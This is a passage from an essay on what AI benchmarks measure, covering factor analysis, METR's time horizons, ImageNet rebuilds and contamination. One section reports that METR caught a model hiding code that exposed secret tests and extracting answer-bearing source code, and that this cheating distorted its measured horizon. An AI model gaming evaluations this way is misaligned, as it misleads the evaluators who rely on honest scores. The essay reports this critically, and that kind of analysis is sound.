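where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. For classics, French, English and mathematics, Spearman's figures give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal. He later suggested that g might be a kind of mental energy, and so gave the pattern in his tables a physical cause.

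Spearman and his successor Cyril Burt used factor analysis, a method that condenses many correlations into a few underlying variables. They named the main variable intelligence, then used it to explain the correlations. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the method will condense any set of correlated numbers, whether or not they have a common cause. Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht retell his argument in *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026). Gould's example was a list of things that had all grown over the past ten years, including his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle. They correlate strongly, but no general factor causes them all to grow. Models' benchmark scores in reading and arithmetic could likewise improve together only because developers work on both.

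Gould also argued that the same correlations can be described in different ways. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described test results in terms of several separate abilities, such as verbal and numerical ability, with no general one. Gould took this to show that the mathematics alone can't establish that g exists.

### Correlation without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had made a more damaging objection in 1916, in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*. He used dice throws to construct artificial test scores that showed Spearman's pattern, although he had put no general factor into them.

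A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine that the mind has 100 small, independent elements, each of which varies equally from person to person, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test draws on. Two tests each draw 50 elements at random. Each element in the first test has an even chance of being in the second, so on average the tests share 25. Only the shared elements make the scores rise and fall together, and the correlation is

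r = shared elements ÷ √(n₁ × n₂) = 25 ÷ √(50 × 50) = 0.5

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of elements the two tests draw on. The overlap varies by chance but is usually between 20 and 30, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

The same reasoning produces Spearman's pattern. If two tests draw on n₁ and n₂ of N elements, they share n₁n₂/N on average, so their correlation is about √(n₁/N) × √(n₂/N). This is a product of two numbers, one for each test, as Spearman's theory requires. A test that draws on 81 of the 100 elements gets the number 0.9, one that draws on 64 gets 0.8, and the two correlate 0.72. Someone who knew only the correlations couldn't tell these tests from Spearman's.

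Suppose there are ten tests, each drawing on a random half of the elements. The chance that a particular element is in all ten is 1 in 1,024, so the tests probably have no element common to all of them. Yet they correlate about 0.5 with each other, and a single component would summarise about 55% of the variation in their scores.

Thomson showed that the correlations are compatible with a mind that has no general ability, not that people have none. If a single ability causes all the scores, improving it should raise all of them, whereas on Thomson's account improving one element raises only the scores of tests that use it. Psychologists can hardly retrain a mind one element at a time, but developers can give a language model extra training in arithmetic alone to see which scores rise. Without such experiments, a general factor in the scores of many language models fits both accounts.

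### The defence of g

Defenders of g reply that it predicts important outcomes, whatever it is. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found that g at age 11 correlated 0.81 with overall exam results at 16. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) estimated the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for flaws in the data and reduced the estimate to 0.31, which is still useful to an employer with many applicants.

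These results justify using the summary, but they don't show what it is. School exams also draw on many of Thomson's elements, so under his account a broad set of tests should predict exam results well.

Gould's book has faced serious criticism. The psychologist Arthur Jensen replied in 1982 that Gould was attacking positions researchers had long abandoned. John Carroll, whose work forms part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, argued in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis, which researchers can use to test whether a general factor fits the data. Thurstone's separate abilities also turned out to correlate with each other, so a general factor reappeared at a higher level. Other critics disputed Gould's claim that the nineteenth-century anatomist Samuel Morton had unconsciously biased his skull measurements. Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured many of the skulls in 2011 and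 found Morton's figures mostly accurate, although the philosopher Michael Weisberg later defended part of Gould's case. The dispute over the skulls has no bearing on whether g is a thing. Carroll's point doesn't answer Thomson either, because a general factor would fit Thomson's data too.

I think the best defence of these scores is that a summary can be useful without corresponding to a real thing. No shop sells the average basket of goods behind a consumer price index, but a government can sensibly use the index to adjust pensions. A rise in the index doesn't make bread more expensive, though, and a pensioner who spends half her income on heating would be wrong to assume that her own costs rose by the same percentage. A benchmark average is likewise harmless to readers who can see what went into it and whose needs resemble that mix, but the delivery company in the earlier example met neither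 condition.

### The museum with everything in it

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues made the best-known version of the objection to AI benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for things you find on a wall and another for carrots. At the end he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

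Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks for general abilities to the museum that was supposed to contain everything. One of their examples is ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose creator described the project as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Another is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose makers presented it as a test of general language understanding. If such benchmarks really measured general abilities, they would expect the makers to have chosen tasks systematically or with reference to a theory of those abilities. Instead, they find that the makers collected whatever was easily available. They cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that machine-learning researchers had competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

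Nobody has specified the population of tasks that "language understanding" covers, so nobody can say whether GLUE is a fair sample of it. The objection can't rest only on the test being finite, because every test is finite and a small sample can support a claim about a large population. Raji and colleagues object to calling these benchmarks general. They don't deny that the benchmarks are useful, and their objection doesn't apply to someone who uses GLUE to compare programs on GLUE's tasks.

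The 2021 paper discusses systems that are long out of date, but people still make such claims. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the model that brought artificial general intelligence (AGI). Astra had nearly mastered ARC Prize's games with one of the two harnesses, but ARC Prize noted that even a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

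### Human tests given to machines

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, criticise researchers who give language models intelligence and personality tests. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, it is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing exists, to interpret the test results as strong evidence of human-like traits.

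Their detailed example is a personality test in which people rate statements such as "I am outgoing" from 1 to 5. Average human scores on its five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66. Random answers would average 3, and so would giving the same answer every time, because half the statements are reversed. A language model that strongly agrees with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" gets scores of 5 and 1, which average 3. Sühr and colleagues report that some fairly large models seem to answer this way. A researcher who finds that a model's averages are close to the human ones could therefore be wrong to conclude that it has a human-like personality.

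They recommend testing for measurement invariance, which means checking that the questions work in the same way in both groups. In their notation, the answer to question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ (xi) is the trait, such as extraversion, λᵢ is the question's loading (how strongly the answer depends on the trait), αᵢ is the starting level of the answer, and εᵢ is noise. Among people, scores for "I am outgoing" and reversed scores for "I am quiet" rise together, because both reflect extraversion. Among models that differ mainly in how readily they agree with things, one score would rise as the other fell. The test would still give these models an extraversion score, but it wouldn't mean the same thing as a person's score.

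The argument is strong against personality tests, which ask people to describe themselves, but weaker against tests of skill. The correct answer to a GSM8K problem is the same for a person and a model, so a model that gives it has succeeded at something, whereas a model that agrees with "I am outgoing" may not behave in an outgoing way. The invariance problem returns when someone infers a wider ability from the GSM8K score, because a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. They want researchers to build tests for AI systems, or recalibrate human tests on them, before naming what the tests measure.

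### Reification inside the model

*Reify This* begins with intelligence tests, but its main target is interpretability research. It therefore challenges realists, who hope this research will find the causes behind benchmark scores.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht concentrate on an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there recorded the numbers inside their model Claude as it processed text, and trained a second program to find recurring patterns in them. One pattern appeared whenever the text or image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. The three critics regard this second program as a modern form of factor analysis. The researchers had Claude itself label the patterns, and the critics think many labels from such work are nonsense. In later experiments by other researchers, for example, a program labelled the word "In" as a space followed by a capital T or D.

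The criticism of the labels is fair, since a name chosen by a program is no better supported than one Spearman chose by hand. But Anthropic's team also ran an experiment, and Spearman had nothing comparable. When they held the numbers associated with the bridge fixed and asked Claude what it was, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence that the pattern affects what the model writes, even if "the concept of the bridge" is the wrong name for it. The Ideas Letter essay is therefore more convincing about the thousands of patterns nobody has tested than about this one.

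Someone other than a measure's proposer can also give it a more ambitious name. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should publish their models' perplexity so that people can compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ in perplexity, although they are almost three years apart, and Zvi concludes that nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. But if the word "intelligence" in Zvi's title were taken literally,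 the similar perplexities would mean that OpenAI's models had barely become more intelligent in that time.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is probably the most influential summary of AI ability at present. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people with relevant expertise typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

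METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the usual notation the curve is

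P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Psychometricians use the same formula for ability, with an item's difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon could easily be a tenth of that. For P to reach 0.8, β(log₂h − log₂t) must equal 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. If β is 0.42, a value chosen for illustration, the logarithms must differ by 3.3, so the task must be about ten times shorter, or 29 minutes. If β were twice as large, the 80% horizon would be 92 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of three.

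The formula can also be used to calculate a horizon for 98% success, which METR thinks some kinds of work require. With β at 0.42, that horizon is 28 seconds, but the figure is unreliable. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the curve can become flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

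### What the time horizon does not mean

A time horizon of two hours measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR says it does not mean that a model can work for two hours before it fails, though it is easily read that way. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore largely reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, rather than an even chance at every two-hour task. Someone who knows which kind of task she has can predict the result far better than someone who knows only the average.

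The human times come from people who are new to the code, so a two-hour task may take much less for an employee who knows the project. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly in other domains. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

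Success rates vary widely by type of task, even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's systems succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of the gap, but a single horizon for "AI research" would still hide it.

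The figures are also imprecise. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That still wasn't enough to measure the next models precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

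### Three horizons for one model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the number can depend on a decision by the evaluators. When METR (2026) tested the model in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In some tasks the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

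| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

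If the time horizon were a thing inside the model, only one of the three rows should be right. But a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may understate what the model can do, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't significantly more capable than its best rivals.

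### How the qualifications disappear

METR has therefore mostly been careful to treat its number as a summary. Problems arise when people cite the number outside the technical report. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praised the report for describing the number's limits but complained that METR's own blog post and tweets had left them out. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

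Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists features of real work that METR's paper had already named as missing from its tasks. The tasks don't involve other people or AI systems, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have serious consequences in few of them. A program must also be able to score every result, which leaves little room for judgement. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He also finds it hard to say what of substance the chart shows at all. But if models complete much longer programming tasks than they did a year earlier, under the same rules, that is substantial information about programming.

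Others have since built new summaries on this one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a general score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete 30- to 40-hour tasks on their own. His estimate describes work, but it comes from converting an index score into a time horizon, without any trials on tasks of that length.

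METR also used Anthropic's index, and found that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR described this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year. That is a reasonable description of the index, but Michell's objection to psychological scales applies to anyone who concludes that ability itself grew twice as fast. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. METR had other evidence for the acceleration, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

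METR has begun to test some of what its chart left out. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). A larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An average over all these tasks would again hide the difference between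 programming and judgement, so anyone who wants to know whether AI can take over research needs the separate results.

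## The view that benchmarks need only rank systems, and what fresh tests show

A researcher choosing between two model designs may not care what a score of 90% means, as long as the better design scores higher. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are mainly useful for such comparisons. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine-learning benchmarks. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but models tend to rank in the same order on both. If he is right, researchers can make progress by keeping whichever design scores highest, without settling what the test measures.

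*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the complaints that fixed tests narrow research, reward gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do, and Hardt accepts most of them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that the tests are fundamentally broken but fixable. He is puzzled that they worked at all. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and competed on the same items for years, which according to textbooks should have made the scores worthless.

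An advantage of the ranking view is that a ranking on one benchmark needs no units. It therefore avoids the objection in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post that criticizes people for calculating trends from scores with no natural units, much as Michell objected to psychological scales. A ranking can also hold when the measurement is very imprecise. Lee concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors, even though METR's interval was too wide to show by how much.

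### Rebuilding a test by the original recipe

Researchers can check this view with a fresh test. They repeat the steps that produced an old dataset, score old models on the new items, and compare both the scores and the order of the models with the original results. In the best-known example, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks.

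For ImageNet, the researchers took photographs from the same website as the originals, Flickr, and from about the same years. They hired workers through the same online marketplace that was used for the originals. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it became its selection frequency. The researchers mixed in original pictures so they could choose new ones with similar frequencies. They removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand and ended up with 10,000, ten for each of 1,000 classes.

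If a model scores lower on the new pictures, the drop has three possible parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

A stands for accuracy, S for the old test set and S′ for the new one. D and D′ are the much larger supplies of pictures that S and S′ were drawn from. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test, which can happen when developers repeatedly adjust their models to do well on it. The second measures the effect of differences between the two supplies, such as the new pictures being harder. The third is chance, which with 10,000 pictures is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point.

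Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than chance could explain. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop (points) | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
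| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

The order hardly changed, and a straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70% on the old test should score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so a ten-point lead grew to about seventeen.

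However, models at the top with almost equal scores changed places. PNASNet ranked first and NASNet fourth on the old test, but they were only 0.4 points apart, and on the new test they tied to one decimal place. The ranking separated designs from different periods, which is enough for Hardt's argument, but a buyer usually wants the best of several good models, and the ranking couldn't reliably identify it.

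### Harder pictures or overfitted models

One model's drop is not enough to tell whether overfitting or harder pictures caused it. Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing older and newer models. The newer models came after more years of adjustment to the same test, so they should have lost more if overfitting had caused the drops, but they generally lost less.

The researchers also made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, changing only how they used the workers' selections:

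| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for each picture | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

This choice changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the range of scores among all the neural networks after AlexNet. A detail of the data cleaning therefore mattered about as much as years of research, which is hard to explain if a score of 83% is a property of the model.

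This explanation is incomplete. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the matched set's 0.73, so on this measure the matched set should have been no harder. The discrepancy may arise because a frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, and a borderline picture can get the same frequency as a clear one by chance. Recht and colleagues say they don't know what made the new pictures harder. They also can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points, because that wouldn't change the models' order or the trend.

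They suggest two reasons why years of competition did so little harm. Researchers mostly build on a new method only when it beats the record, so they learn little from the test about individual pictures. They also try only a narrow range of models, trained in similar ways on the same data, and few of these could do well on the test by accident. Neither of these conditions would protect a test from someone deliberately exploiting it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on how AI agents take shortcuts, mentions an attack that was used to climb a public leaderboard.

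A simple model in the 2019 paper shows how scores can fall while the order holds. Suppose each AI model has one skill level s, and the difficulty of the pictures varies around an average μ with standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Take σ = 1. With μ = 0, a model with s = 1 gets 76% and one with s = 1.5 gets 86%. On a harder test, with μ = 0.5, they get 64% and 76%. Both scores fall, the weaker model's falls further, and the order stays the same.

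Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Its crucial assumption is that one number describes each model's skill at every picture. If instead one model is better at dogs and another at ships, a new test with more ships can reverse their ranking.

### Carrying the order to different data

Rebuilding ImageNet doesn't show whether better ImageNet models also do better on other sets of images. Kornblith and colleagues studied this in another 2019 paper. According to Recht and colleagues' summary, better ImageNet models usually do better on other sets too, and the relationship is again close to a straight line. However, Kornblith's team retrained each model on the new task before testing it. They also used existing datasets, so their results can't rule out overfitting.

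Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further by building a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it. They drew it from noisy web pages and matched ImageNet only in size and number of classes. When they trained the main model architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each architecture's improvement over earlier ones also correlated strongly across the two datasets.

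ImageNot is the best evidence for the ranking view, but it ranks architectures. AlexNet trained on ImageNot has the same architecture as AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but it is a different model. The result therefore shows that ImageNet helped researchers find better architectures, not that a trained model that leads on one dataset will lead on another.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by searching the captions of a huge collection of web images. The new images within each class were much more varied than the originals, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. Absolute scores again did not carry over to new data, as Hardt would expect.

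Even for designs, the ImageNot result may not be typical. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers often revise their conclusions about which design or algorithm is best when they change the experimental settings. ImageNet's designs spanned a decade of large improvements, and large differences are more likely than small ones to persist when settings change.

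People are the clearest exception to the line that models follow. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues compared five people trained for the task with models up to 2020. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original test and 11% higher on the rebuilt one. The rebuilt test evidently added less difficulty for people than for models. The models kept their order, but their comparison with people, which journalists care about most, depended on which set of pictures the researchers used.

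### Leaked items in language-model tests

One of the conditions that kept the ImageNet ranking stable does not hold for language models. Researchers trained most ImageNet models on the same images, but each language model developer assembles its own training text, much of it from the web, and often keeps it secret. That text may include test items, and may include more of them for one model than for another.

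Developers can search their own data for such contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, in three ways. A search for identical stretches of text would find the problem about the girl who sells clips if someone had copied it. A search for near-duplicates would find it with a few words changed. A comparison of meaning might catch a version about a boy who sells 48 stamps one week and half as many the next. A computer can compare these pairs of texts, about five million in all, but a developer's whole training collection is far larger.

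Many contamination checks search only for identical text. BAITBENCH reviews earlier work which found that paraphrased items get past these checks. Contamination can also come from training data that was derived from a benchmark rather than copied from it. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in how a model behaves. For example, Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found models that could reproduce the stored fixes for certain tasks.

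A fresh test removes the need to search training data for test problems, because no model can have memorised problems that didn't exist when its developer trained it. In 2024, a team at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of new problems that follow GSM8K's specification. The same year, a team at Apple made GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers.

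Many models did worse on GSM1k's new problems. Some families lost several points, while the strongest models of the time lost little. By contrast, in the ImageNet study all the models fell by roughly the same amount. Uneven drops can change the ranking, because a model that loses eight points falls behind a rival that started five points lower and loses nothing. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the results are mainly a warning about how rankings can go wrong.

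### Practice at the kind of question

A developer can gain an advantage without any leaked test questions. Suppose a company trains its model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions, none of them from the benchmark. This breaks no rule, but the model will do better on a multiple-choice benchmark than a rival that has seen few such questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task, and show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that it can change how models rank.

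They studied 56 base models, which are models that developers have trained on text but not yet adapted for conversation. The two main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. Accuracy also tends to rise with the amount of computation that goes into training a model, so the researchers had to allow for that. They fitted the formula

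A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy and C is the computation. Below the threshold c, a model guesses and gets the chance score r, which is 25% when there are four options. Above it, accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

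The researchers then gave every model the same extra training (fine-tuning). For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, which erased the newer models' advantage.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers gave practice only to copies of the older models. These copies gained an advantage over the originals much like that of the newer models, and it vanished when both groups received more practice. This shows that the remedy can remove an advantage whose cause is known.

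The second experiment used ARC, a set of school science questions (unrelated to ARC Prize's games), and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators normally score these without listing the options, by checking which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. They had a large advantage when the researchers listed the options for the same questions and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it without the list. Memorised answers are unlikely to produce this pattern, so the newer models were probably just better at the multiple-choice format.

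For GSM8K the interpretation is less certain. Practice at choosing a letter teaches a model nothing about history or law, but practice on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics. If one developer had taught its model more arithmetic than another, the models would differ in real ability, and the extra training would erase that difference too. The corrected ranking would then show which model learns the most from the same training, while the original ranking shows which model is currently better.

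The correction moved models by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively. Some of this would happen by chance, because many of the models have similar scores. But whole families also moved. Before the correction, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models at the same level of computation, and Pythia models did no better than chance at any size. Afterward, all three families followed about the same trend. Progress since November 2023, measured as the improvement in the best accuracy at each level of computation, shrank to a sixth of its apparent size.

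### Equal practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and eventually everyone adopted it. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same practice before the test, since nobody can reliably detect or forbid such practice.

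Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale, with 24 benchmarks and 61 models. Because current benchmarks often rank models differently, even when they aim at similar skills, the researchers gave each model the same training for a benchmark before testing it.

Paper Notes' *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a third-party summary, reports that the average agreement between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, as measured by Kendall's τ (tau). τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, this means that average agreement rose from 76% of pairs to 88%, so equal practice would remove about half of the disagreements.

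This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from unequal preparation, but the corrected ranking measures something different from the usual one. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a ranking of what models can achieve after adaptation, and they still recommend direct tests for models that people will use as they are. The corrected ranking is relevant to a hospital that plans to train a model on its own records, but a school that wants a ready-made homework tutor needs to know how well a model performs without further training.

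The method also has practical limits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a fair comparison takes a lot of extra training, which the evaluator has to pay for. For many tasks, suitable practice material is expensive or doesn't exist, and a developer may have private material that nobody else can match. Outsiders also can't freely retrain the strongest commercial models, which are the ones most people want to compare.

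### What an order leaves out

If five models can all give a novice working instructions for making a weapon, the one ranked safest is still dangerous. Similarly, the best of five tutors may be too unreliable for a child who works alone. Decisions like these require knowing the level of performance, and the ImageNet experiments show that benchmarks get levels wrong most easily.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks are both right, because they want the scores for different purposes. If a test's scores are all 12 points too high, a researcher can still use them to tell which models are better, but a regulator who has set a threshold of 80% can't rely on them, because a model whose true score is 68% would pass. Hardt's defence therefore applies to benchmarks in research, and does not support the most public uses of their scores, in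 advertisements and in law.

Rankings also become less stable when they combine several tests. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 60 in mathematics, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A leads 75 to 72.5. If mathematics counts double, B leads 73.3 to 70. Neither weighting is wrong, and a company that chose the weights after seeing the scores could often determine which model ranked first.

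Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of units, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. If A beats B on two tests and B beats A on a third, A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. If two weak models are added that come third and fourth on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that test and its average rank becomes 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

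Hardt's essay points out that this can happen in popular benchmarks that combine many tasks. He compares such benchmarks to elections, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates, and voting theorists have long known that no method of combining votes is perfect. The more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. This is a problem for ranking models by general ability, because a broad ability seems to require varied tasks. Hardt concludes that the stability of the ImageNet years doesn't extend to these benchmarks.

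### A test of rankings at the frontier

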